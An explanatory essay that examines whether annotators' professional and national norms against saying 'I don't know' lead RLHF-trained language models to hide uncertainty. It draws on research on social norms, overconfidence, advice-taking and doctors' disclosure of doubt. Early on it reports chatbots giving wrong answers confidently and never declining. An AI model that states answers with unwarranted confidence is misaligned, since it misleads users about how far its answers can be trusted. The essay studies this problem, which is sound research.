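# Norms about admitting ignorance as a source of bias in AI training data

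## How people's judgements enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of existing writing. After this phase it is fluent and has a lot of information, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully. It learns to do so in a second phase, post-training, which uses people's judgements directly. Some people write answers for the model to imitate, and some compare the model's own answers and pick the better one. Training on those comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

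Models trained in this way have often given wrong answers without any sign of doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from a snippet. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. One proposed explanation is that in some lines of work, and perhaps in some countries, people lose respect if they say "I don't know". People who bring that expectation to writing and comparing answers for training may mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and the model may learn from them not to admit it.

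### One question, from first answer to final reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A user might ask, for example, which of the small bones in the wrist breaks most often.

First, a person answers a medical question, for example with "The scaphoid." An annotator is anyone a developer pays or recruits to label, compare or grade text for a model. An expert demonstrator is someone with professional knowledge, such as a physician, who writes answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI used non-specialist contractors for both jobs. The developers then train the model to reproduce such answers, on about 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case. If no demonstrator ever answers "I don't know", this training gives the model no example of it.

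Next, the model produces several new answers to the question and an annotator compares them. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the annotator chose. The datasets open to outside analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). They usually omit the reason for the choice. An annotator who rejected "It's probably the scaphoid" may have disliked the "probably" or found the other answer clearer.

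The researchers then fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The formula that connects choices to scores comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that an annotator chooses A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, which rises to 73% with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. Fitting the reward model means looking for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

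Suppose a hundred annotators see "The scaphoid" beside "It's probably the scaphoid", and 60 choose the first. The best-fitting scores put the unhedged answer about 0.4 points ahead. Because the formula pools all the annotators' choices, the same gap could arise if everyone leaned slightly towards the unhedged answer, or if 20 always chose it and the other 80 had no preference. Lambert makes the general point in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that one score compresses helpfulness, tone, length and much else, including the annotator's psychology and culture.

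In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores the answers without further labelling by annotators. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the demonstrators. If people split 60/40 in favour of unhedged wording, the language model can learn to use it more than 60% of the time, because that wording scores higher every time. The penalty limits how far training can push the model in this direction.

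Reward models of this kind were imprecise. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of the annotators it had learned from about 72% of the time, roughly as often as those annotators agreed with each other.

Since 2022, many developers have adopted direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They also use language models, called LLM judges, instead of people to grade or compare answers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' public documents, quotes Meta's Llama team as stating in 2024 that most of its training data was model-generated. It also finds that recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention how the companies use human-collected data, if they use it at all. A human norm could still reach a model trained this way indirectly, through a judge that learned from people's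 choices, but its influence would be harder to trace.

### Four wordings of one answer

A speaker can express more or less confidence in an answer without changing its content. Hedges are phrases that lower the speaker's commitment to the answer, and boosters are phrases that raise it. (Ulmer and colleagues call them weakeners and strengtheners.) A plain statement has neither. A speaker who hedges still gives an answer, while one who admits ignorance gives none and says they don't know.

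| Form | Example | What calibration would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | The scaphoid. | Right nearly always, since the reader gets no warning |
| Boosted | I'm certain it's the scaphoid. | Right even more dependably than a plain statement |
| Hedged | It's probably the scaphoid. | Right more often than not, with a real share of errors |
| Admission of ignorance | I don't know. | Kept for questions where a guess would be too unreliable to offer |

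Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. It can be tested exactly when confidence is given as a number. Of all the answers a model gives at 45% confidence, 45 in 100 should be correct. Words are less exact, and matching them to percentages takes interpretation. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Speakers also hedge out of politeness, particularly towards someone of higher status, and express more certainty to persuade, so an annotator may read "probably" as either doubt or politeness.

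A model's wording can also fail to match its internal confidence. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is 70% confident on each of 50 questions, gets 35 right, and words every answer as a plain statement. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who trusts the wording is misled by the 15 wrong answers.

A useful way to study annotators is to compare two answers that differ only in expressed confidence. The first three rows of the table supply such pairs. If an annotator consistently prefers one answer in a pair, the wording must be the cause. "I don't know" can't be paired this way because it doesn't mention the scaphoid. An annotator who rejects it may disapprove of admitting ignorance, or may just want the question answered.

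### Who the annotators are

General crowd workers did much of the early work. For the research that preceded the first Claude model, Anthropic hired people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later through the freelancing site Upwork. Chalkidis reports that 68% were White and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic did not select workers for agreement with its researchers, and largely let them interpret "helpful" and "honest" for themselves, which left plenty of room for their own norms to affect their judgements.

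OpenAI used annotators from several countries. In the project behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the annotators who answered an optional survey were American and 30% were Filipino. For InstructGPT, the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, another 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. In the original table, 53% gave their ethnicity as "Southeast Asian", which Chalkidis misreports as the share living in Southeast Asia. The published results include education but not occupation.

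The clearest example of judgements from credentialed professionals is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for questions in other languages. For general questions, 57.3% of annotators were in the United States and 16.9% in Britain. For code, 25.3% were in the United States, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt. These figures record location, which is a poor guide to nationality, since an Egyptian engineer working in Toronto counts under Canada.

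In the same dataset, annotators on the multilingual questions gave mild verdicts ("slightly better") more often than the other annotators did. This difference may not reflect national culture. A different vendor, Translated, managed the multilingual group, and Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The verdicts also show only how firmly the annotators judged, not how they treated a hedge in somebody else's answer.

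Three to five annotators judged each item. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best and discarded the item if even those were far apart. This filtering would tend to remove a norm that only a minority of annotators held and keep one that most of them shared.

### How little companies disclose

Little is known about the people who annotate data for current commercial models. Chalkidis reviewed the documents for six model families from five companies and found details of annotators' backgrounds only for a few early projects. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contain no information on how the companies hired or prepared annotators. Anthropic writes in its later documents that it works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource this work around the world, mainly to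 poorer countries, but Chalkidis found no acknowledgement of this in the companies' own accounts.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. One indicator covers how the people who produce data are paid, where they are located and what labour protections they have, but not their profession.

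Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, and Wan and colleagues name Turing and Mercor among the companies entering the business. But Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training, in which contracts often restrict release and outsiders normally never see the instructions. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists "Who is completing the data?" among its open questions. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of a commercial model's preference pairs came from, for example, physicians or annotators in the Philippines.

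### Whose preferences the labels record

Even a full census of annotators would not settle whose judgements a model learns, because annotators work under instruction. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses "extension" for projects where annotators act for the designers and apply their preferences. Its main example is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and chose annotators partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. They also generally told annotators to skip items beyond their expertise.

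Ouyang and colleagues instructed annotators to reward "epistemic humility", and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers did not test their suspicion by removing the instruction. Still, the case suggests that human feedback does not always punish uncertainty.

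Other instructions could have the opposite effect, regardless of professional or national norms. While labelling the training data, OpenAI's annotators had to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and "I don't know" is seldom the most helpful reply. The guidelines for the final evaluations reversed that priority but ruled out one kind of hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, so an annotator who marks down "It's not totally clear" is correcting an error.

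### The claim in five links

DeVilling asserts the strong version of the claim, for human raters in general: "They penalize responses that admit uncertainty or say 'I don't know.'" The essay describes itself as conceptual and offers no new measurements. For what annotators prefer, it cites OpenAI's summarization project, in which they compared summaries. That is thin support for a statement about how people judge answers to factual questions, so the statement needs testing. The version that blames profession and nationality adds further steps, and it holds only if all of these do:

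1. People hold the norm. In some roles there is a shared expectation that one should not say "I don't know", and others disapprove of those who do.
2. The norm differs by profession and nation. If it were equally strong everywhere, hiring different annotators would change nothing.
3. It affects their labels and demonstrations. The norm has to carry over from a clinic or an office to paid work on a machine's answers, under someone else's instructions.
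4. Reward models learn it. The penalty has to survive filtering and pooling, and show up as lower scores for answers that admit uncertainty.
5. Training amplifies it, so that the finished model avoids such answers more than the annotators' choices alone would warrant.

People who follow a norm against admitting ignorance may not apply it to a language model. A surgeon who would never admit ignorance to a patient might be glad to see a chatbot do it. A reward model can also penalize hedging for reasons unrelated to the norm. Some reward models in the work that Ulmer and colleagues review score hedged answers below plain ones, but they would do the same if their annotators had merely found direct answers more useful.

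## What a norm against admitting ignorance is, and what resembles it

A norm is only one of several reasons people might avoid saying "I don't know" or dislike hearing it. Some people are overconfident and rarely notice that they don't know. Others just want an answer. The first link of the claim holds only if people have the norm itself, so the definition has to exclude these other reasons.

### What makes a rule a social norm

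The philosopher Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, defines social norms by what people expect of one another. The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the exact conditions. Take a firm of tax advisers and the rule "Never tell a client that you don't know." The rule is a social norm in the firm if enough of the advisers fit this description:

- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to meetings with clients.
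- They prefer to follow it on condition that they believe two things: that enough of their colleagues follow it, and that enough of their colleagues think they ought to follow it too.

Some advisers will follow the rule only if they also believe that colleagues might reward them for following it or punish them for breaking it. Bicchieri allows for this but does not require it, so a norm can exist without any penalty. The claim about AI training data is that people lose respect when they admit ignorance, so it concerns a norm with penalties.

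The words "on condition that" separate norms from habits and personal standards. People brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect others to, so Bicchieri does not count this as a norm. Similarly, an adviser is not following a norm if she would keep bluffing after learning that all her colleagues freely say "I don't know".

Self-interest is another rival explanation. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain if most of them complied. The firm fits this definition if bluffing exposes each adviser to embarrassing errors but earns the firm a reputation for always having the answer. If bluffing wins an adviser more clients, self-interest is enough to explain it.

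Watching people is a poor way to detect a rule against doing something, because there is nothing to see when they obey it. If no adviser in the firm ever says "I don't know", they may be obeying a rule, or they may know all the answers. Bicchieri concludes that researchers have to find out what people believe and expect. Training data has the same problem. If a set of expert answers never includes "I don't know", the experts may have felt unable to say it, or they may have skipped the questions they couldn't answer, as OpenAI told its annotators to do.

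People can also be wrong about what others expect. Bicchieri cites a survey of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. When people hide their dislike of a rule, each may take the others' compliance as a sign of approval, and the rule survives although most would drop it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who asks tax advisers only whether they personally mind hearing "I don't know" could therefore miss a norm that governs the whole firm.

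Norms apply to kinds of situation, and people often follow them without thinking. In a new situation, they look for a similar, familiar one and do what is normal there. A tax adviser who grades a chatbot's answers might treat the task like supervising a junior colleague or like checking a search engine, perhaps without noticing the choice. The firm's rule would seem relevant only in the first case.

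### Three kinds of overconfidence

People who feel sure of an answer have no ignorance to admit, as far as they can tell. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, show that researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, and illustrate each with a quiz:

- **Overestimation** is believing that you did better than you did. A student gets three questions out of ten right and believes he got five.
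- **Overplacement** is wrongly believing that you did better than others. A student thinks her score is the best in the class, but half the class scored higher.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that a belief is accurate. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five. If their certainty were justified, no more than about ten would have been wrong.

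A person can make one of these errors and the opposite of another. Suppose everyone expects to score five on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everyone scores two. A student has only a rough sense of how she did, so she guesses a score between her actual result and what she expected, perhaps three. She knows even less about the others and guesses that they scored four. She has overestimated her own score while placing herself below everyone else. On an easy quiz the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy found both patterns in earlier research and in their own experiment. Professionals may therefore wrongly assume that their colleagues know the answers to hard questions, which would make admitting ignorance seem more shameful than it is.

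Overprecision is the easiest of the three to mistake for a norm. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right figure less than half the time. People this sure of their knowledge will seldom say "I don't know", whether or not their colleagues would disapprove.

Suppose two tax advisers each answer ten obscure questions without hedging and get three right. Ana privately thought each of her answers was 90% likely to be right. Ben put each of his at 30%, so he was perfectly calibrated, but he expected his colleagues to look down on him if he admitted doubt. Their clients can't tell the difference without asking both advisers for their private probabilities, ideally with money at stake. Training in calibration might help Ana, but Ben is already calibrated and would instead need colleagues who didn't think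 less of him for admitting doubt.

### Four annotators, one label

Annotators' choices are even harder to interpret than advisers' silence. Suppose four annotators get the question about the most commonly broken wrist bone and compare "I don't know" with "The scaphoid." All four choose "The scaphoid." The first thinks an adviser should never say "I don't know." The second thinks a competent assistant should know the answer because it is in any anatomy textbook. The third doesn't object to the phrase but finds it useless to the user. The fourth would have accepted either reply but followed guidelines that put helpfulness first.

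All four annotators made the same choice, and the dataset doesn't record their reasons. Only one of them applied anything like a norm against admitting ignorance, and nobody could tell which one from the labels.

Researchers could learn more by changing the task. They could use a matched pair, such as "The scaphoid" and "It's probably the scaphoid", so that both answers help the user equally. They could also vary the correct answer, so that "I don't know" is sometimes the right reply. For example, if a user writes, "I fell on my hand and my wrist hurts. Which bone did I break?", nobody can tell without an examination, and "You broke your scaphoid" is a reckless guess. The table shows what each annotator would probably choose.

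| Reason for rejecting "I don't know" | Plain or hedged version of the same answer | "I don't know" or a guess, when nobody could know |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser should never say it | Plain, if the objection extends to hedges | The guess |
| The answer is easy to find | Plain on easy questions, no fixed preference on hard ones | "I don't know" |
| It doesn't help the user | No strong preference | The guess, unless it seems likely to mislead |
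| The guidelines put helpfulness first | No strong preference | Whichever the guidelines favour |

If the guidelines were rewritten to favour candour, an annotator who had only been following them should choose differently at once. An annotator who objects to admissions of ignorance is harder to isolate, because someone can hate "I don't know" and still accept "probably". Asking annotators to choose between two refusals would test for the objection more directly. "I can't tell from this" and "It's impossible to tell from this" both withhold an answer, but only the first presents the gap in knowledge as the speaker's own. An annotator who consistently prefers the second probably dislikes the admission itself.

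Even that result would show only a personal attitude. To establish a norm in Bicchieri's sense, researchers would also have to ask annotators what they think their colleagues do and expect, and check whether the annotators' own choices change when those beliefs change.

### Whether listeners prefer confident advisers

People everywhere may prefer advisers who sound sure because they take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a tendency psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". If so, annotators of any profession or nationality would mark down uncertain answers, and a norm against admitting ignorance would not be needed to explain their ratings.

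Price and Stone tested for it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them the adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. According to Wake Forest University, where Stone taught, the advisers assessed 24 stocks, and students credited the more confident one with more correct judgements even when this was false.

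Later research by Tenney and colleagues, and by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, found that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones at least when they can't easily find out who was right, according to *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023). *When leaders disclose uncertainty* (Løhre and Teigen, 2023) reviews earlier work and reports that confident witnesses and advisers lose more credibility than hesitant ones when their errors come to light. It adds that such feedback is often late, costly or missing, so confident advisers can keep their advantage however often they are wrong.

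In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about uncertain events, such as that day's baseball games, and then rated it or chose between two advisers. Some advisers expressed doubt about themselves, saying "I am not sure, but I think" before naming the Chicago Cubs as the likely winners. Others sounded confident but gave uncertain forecasts, such as a 57% chance of a Cubs win or a basketball score between 197 and 217 points.

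Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". They did not rate advisers lower for giving probabilities or ranges, or for calling one result "more likely" than another, and sometimes rated them higher. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that most participants also preferred such advisers when they had to choose. It mentions one exception, which is that people disliked a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. This matters here because "probably" is a common hedge, and far more natural than a percentage in an answer about wrist bones.

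Ratings may not predict what people do, so in 2023 Gaertig and Simmons measured whether people followed the advice. They ran 12 studies, most of them about sports results, with 17,615 participants. Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's for a cash bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, those who saw the range followed the advice more often, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In ten of the studies the adviser was a statistical model, which makes the result more relevant to AI than most research on human advisers.

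The range might make an adviser more believable, since nobody knows a score in advance. It also lets people see when their own guess is far-fetched. "I don't know" has neither benefit, because it gives people no estimate to follow or compare with their own.

### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the speaker

Research on statistics in the news separates trust in a claim from trust in the person who makes it, which an annotator's label combines. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first experiment, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Other groups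 read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures.

Across the four experiments, the verbal warning reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the range reduced it by 0.15. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 with the verbal warning and hardly changed with the range (0.03). Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because readers have just learned that it is less exact than it looked. When they repeated the test with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate made it seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in tests of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants,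 a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

Løhre and Teigen tested the distinction between facts and speaker more directly, by changing two words. Participants from Britain and Ireland read about a chief executive choosing between two projects and a health minister choosing between two strategies. The leader said either "it is quite uncertain" or "I am quite uncertain" which option was better, and chose one anyway. Other participants read versions in which the leader was certain. Participants then rated the leader's competence on a seven-point scale:

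| | "It is uncertain" | "I am uncertain" | "It is certain" | "I am certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (259 people) | 4.69 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Repeat (632 people) | 4.10 | 3.58 | 5.23 | 5.22 |

The impersonal wording removed the penalty for uncertainty in the first study but only about a third of it in the larger repeat. In a further study with 221 people, the difference between the two wordings was not significant. Another 187 people compared two managers and, on average, judged the one who said "it is uncertain" more competent and the one who said "I am uncertain" more honest. An annotator might therefore reward or punish the same admission depending on whether the guidelines emphasize competence or honesty.

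Løhre and Teigen also asked participants what a chief executive should do. When the question used impersonal wording, 67% preferred one who was open about uncertainty. With personal wording, 58% did, which was not clearly above half. So people who say they want candour may still think less of those who show it, and annotators' survey answers about candour could be a poor guide to their labels.

Confident advisers do best when their errors stay hidden, and advisers who express uncertainty do worst when they doubt their own knowledge. These two conditions account for much of the disagreement between these studies, but not all of it. In some of their 2023 studies, Gaertig and Simmons varied whether participants knew how well the adviser had done before, and this did not change the effect of adding a range. Price and Stone's calibrated adviser expressed doubt about the stocks, in numbers, but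 the students still preferred the overconfident adviser, perhaps because they thought an estimate close to 0% or 100% gave them more to act on.

It may also matter whether the answer is knowable. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflect saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation was highly certain. Doubt about who will win a game can look like good judgement because nobody can be sure, whereas doubt about which wrist bone is most commonly broken looks like a gap in the adviser's education because the answer is in textbooks. Findings about sports forecasts may therefore overstate how much uncertainty annotators tolerate when they grade factual answers.

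An annotator usually sees a chatbot's answer once and never learns how it turned out, and "I don't know" is plainly about the speaker. Both conditions make listeners more likely to judge the admission harshly, so annotators could mark it down as ordinary listeners do, even without a professional or national norm. The participants in these experiments were mostly students and members of the public in the United States, Britain and Ireland, and the researchers were not comparing professions or countries. The advisers in them also nearly always gave an answer, so the results are better evidence about hedges than about admissions of ignorance.

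### Hedges from an AI partner

A hedge can also reduce support for an answer because people treat the hedge as information. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. A person who could see the finished pattern told an AI system which piece to place, and the AI picked from 24 similar-looking pieces that the person couldn't see. In the recordings used for the experiment, the AI picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

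The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in Britain and asked whether, in the human player's place, they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to check, or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages. With the original messages, which seldom expressed doubt, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones, so they could not tell wrong moves from right ones. When the messages also described the chosen piece precisely, people accepted 57% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones.

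Another group saw the same descriptions, but the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, added hedges to some of the wrong ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, and people accepted right moves almost as often as before. No real system could hedge this accurately, because it would have to know when it was wrong. So another group saw hedges wherever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty, which put them on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged right moves dropped from 87% to 49%, though this is based on only 13 moves and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

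People seem to have taken the hedge as evidence that the move was wrong. That is sensible if they can't see the piece, but it misleads them when the hedge is misplaced. They could react this way without any norm against admitting uncertainty. An annotator who can't check an answer may likewise reject "It's probably the scaphoid" because "probably" makes the scaphoid seem like the wrong bone.

That gives a fifth reason for the same label, and whether researchers can rule it out depends on how they present the answers. If annotators score one answer at a time, a hedge can make them doubt the answer. But if they see "The scaphoid" and "It's probably the scaphoid" side by side, both answers name the same bone and are either both right or both wrong, so a preference for the plain version must have some other cause.

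## Which professions discourage "I don't know"

Hiring doctors rather than lawyers to write and grade a model's answers would change what the model learns about doubt only if the two professions treat doubt differently. To look for such differences, many researchers measure professionals' calibration, some count how often professionals admit ignorance, and a few test whether clients or managers think less of those who do. Calibration is the weakest evidence of a norm, since overconfident people may be unaware of their ignorance rather than hiding it.

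Medicine offers the most to work with, because researchers have recorded what doctors actually say to patients.

### How doctors learn to sound certain

The sociologist Renée Fox observed students at Cornell University Medical College from 1953 to 1958 and called what they went through "training for uncertainty". The students discovered that they hadn't mastered all of medical knowledge, and that medicine has no answer to many questions. When they were stuck, they had trouble telling which of the two was the reason. One student quoted in *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* (Fox, 1980) called the two possibilities "your fault" and "the fault of the field".

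That difficulty makes admitting ignorance riskier. A doctor can attribute the gap in knowledge to the field by saying "Medicine has no explanation for this", or to themselves by saying "I don't know". Løhre and Teigen's participants tended to judge the personal wording more harshly. But a young doctor who can't tell whether the answer is in a textbook risks being wrong if they use the impersonal wording.

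Over four years, the students became more candid about uncertainty, but they also learned to display enough "certitude" to make decisions and reassure patients. So Fox did not find a simple ban on admitting ignorance. In an earlier study, Fox had watched research physicians on a hospital ward joke about uncertainty and bet on a patient's diagnosis, or even on whether the patient would live. These physicians evidently saw no shame in doubt among colleagues, so any rule against showing it must have been about patients.

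The physician Joseph Fins revisits Fox's student diaries in the Hastings Center's *Omicron, the Legacy of Renée Fox, and the Uncertain Practice of Medicine*. One third-year student's view suggests that the freedom to admit ignorance comes with seniority. The student was sure that doctors at "the higher levels of medicine" admit their ignorance, but thought that students had to believe in the rule rather than the exception.

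Jay Katz, a psychoanalyst who taught at Yale Law School, thought the problem was much older than modern medical schools. He wrote about it in an article, *Why Doctors Don't Disclose Uncertainty* (1984), and a book, *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984), which traces doctors' silence back to ancient medicine. *Introduction to "The Silent World of Doctor and Patient"* (Capron, 1987) describes the book as a call to doctors to overcome their fear of revealing doubts. Thomas Duffy, a professor of medicine at Yale, objected that Katz focused too much on surgeons, and that medicine had become certain enough to make so much disclosure unrealistic and unnecessary. Capron notes that other writers read the same history as a divided tradition in which some authorities always favoured openness.

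Teachers still make similar complaints about medical training. *Dealing with uncertainty* (Harendza, 2024) argues that multiple-choice exams suggest to students that there is always a correct answer, and that students develop ways to hide their uncertainty. *Facing uncertainty in primary care* (Dreher, Scharli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors training for general practice in south-west Germany. Some feared that admitting uncertainty would make them look incompetent, and one described uncertainty as a "no-go" in earlier training. But one trainee found it "a relief and just ethical" to tell patients about such insecurity. Another recalled that the hospital had tried to minimize uncertainty with extensive tests, which would not be practical in a GP's surgery. The pressure to look certain may therefore differ between branches of medicine as well as between professions,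 although doctors who have chosen general practice may judge hospitals harshly.

Researchers often measure doctors' attitudes with the Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scale, a questionnaire that Gerrity and colleagues introduced in 1990 and revised in 1995. The revised version measures doctors' anxiety about uncertainty, their worry about bad outcomes, and their reluctance to tell patients about uncertainty or colleagues about mistakes. The five questions about disclosing uncertainty measure a doctor's own reluctance, not what the doctor believes colleagues do or expect, so a high score is not by itself evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

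The scores have some connection with behaviour. In *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000), researchers taped 216 patients' visits to 43 doctors at an American clinic, and doctors who rated themselves as more reluctant to disclose uncertainty expressed it less often. Reluctance also varies with personality. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviews 16 studies, including a German survey of 228 general practitioners. Doctors who scored high on neuroticism were more reluctant to disclose uncertainty, while more extraverted and conscientious doctors communicated it more. A profession-wide rule would not explain these differences between doctors.

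### What doctors say when they don't know

Epstein and colleagues sent actors posing as patients with chest pain to 100 primary care doctors around Rochester, New York, and secretly recorded the visits. The actors said a total of 613 times that they were worried it could be "something serious". The doctors acknowledged the concern in 40% of cases, asked further clinical questions in 17% and expressed empathy in 6%, according to an American health agency's summary, *Physicians should empathize with patients who are worried*. Cox and colleagues report that statements such as "I don't know" were the least common response, even though one of the two scripts described pain with no clear explanation.

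In another American study in the same review, Seaburn and colleagues sent actors presenting ambiguous symptoms to 23 doctors. Ten tended to acknowledge the ambiguity and ask what the patient thought, while the other 13 tended to deny it and offer a diagnosis early. When doctors acknowledged ambiguity, they nearly always added an instruction about what to do next, so a bare "I don't know" was rare even in the more open group.

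In the 2000 study of taped visits, doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of visits, which seems to contradict this. But the researchers counted expressions of uncertainty anywhere in the visit, and a doctor discussing a long-standing illness and its treatment has many chances to voice doubt. Epstein's team examined replies to one frightening question. A doctor could easily say "I'm not sure" about a dose and still avoid saying it when a patient asks about cancer.

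Fertility doctors in Italy often said "I don't know" in consultations. Menichetti, Gerwing and colleagues (2021), in *Saying "I Don't Know"*, analysed 15 hours of video from 20 consultations between couples and ten doctors. They searched for "non lo so" ("I don't know") and close variants, including "we don't know" and impersonal versions, and found 82 instances, or about one every 11 minutes. Individual consultations had between none and 15. The doctors meant the words literally in 73 instances and used "I" in 70. Patients prompted more than a third of these statements and did not seem to find them unacceptable.

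The doctors most often admitted ignorance about cost (11 instances), followed by aspects of treatment (ten) and timing (nine). Nobody expects a physician to memorize a price list, so it is easy to admit not knowing a price. Fertility medicine also has large, familiar gaps in knowledge, and a couple who ask why an embryo failed to develop may already suspect that no doctor could tell them. Other areas of medicine may still discourage "I don't know", but these doctors show that being a doctor is not enough to stop someone saying it.

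### Why doctors hold back

In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Cox, Hatfield and Fritz, 2024), 36 British hospital doctors read four cases without a certain diagnosis and told an interviewer exactly what they would tell a typical patient. To avoid prompting them, the researchers advertised the study as being about communication in general. The doctors rarely said outright that they had no definite diagnosis or that their working diagnosis might be wrong, and more often hedged. In one case, irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely explanation but no test could confirm it. Some doctors called it "the most likely diagnosis", and others gave it as the diagnosis.

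The doctors' reasons included fear of seeming incompetent, but many had other motives, such as sparing patients anxiety or building trust. The desire to avoid worrying people is common enough that *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) is devoted to arguing against it. A doctor who keeps quiet out of kindness would have no reason to object when anyone else says "I don't know" where no frightened patient is listening.

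Specialists at a Hungarian university came closest to stating a norm. *Medical educators' experiences on medically unexplained symptoms and intercultural communication* (Sallay, Martos and colleagues, 2022) reports on three focus groups with 13 participants. In one group, four specialists from psychiatry, neurology and emergency care said that their role forbade uncertainty even when they had no clear diagnosis. One thought "it's not OK when the patient sees the physician being uncertain" and tried to show "a calm, determined action" instead. A norm requires this kind of belief about what a role demands, but the researchers did not ask whether colleagues would disapprove of a doctor who behaved differently, or whether these four would behave differently if their colleagues did. One group of four also can't represent Hungarian doctors or the profession as a whole.

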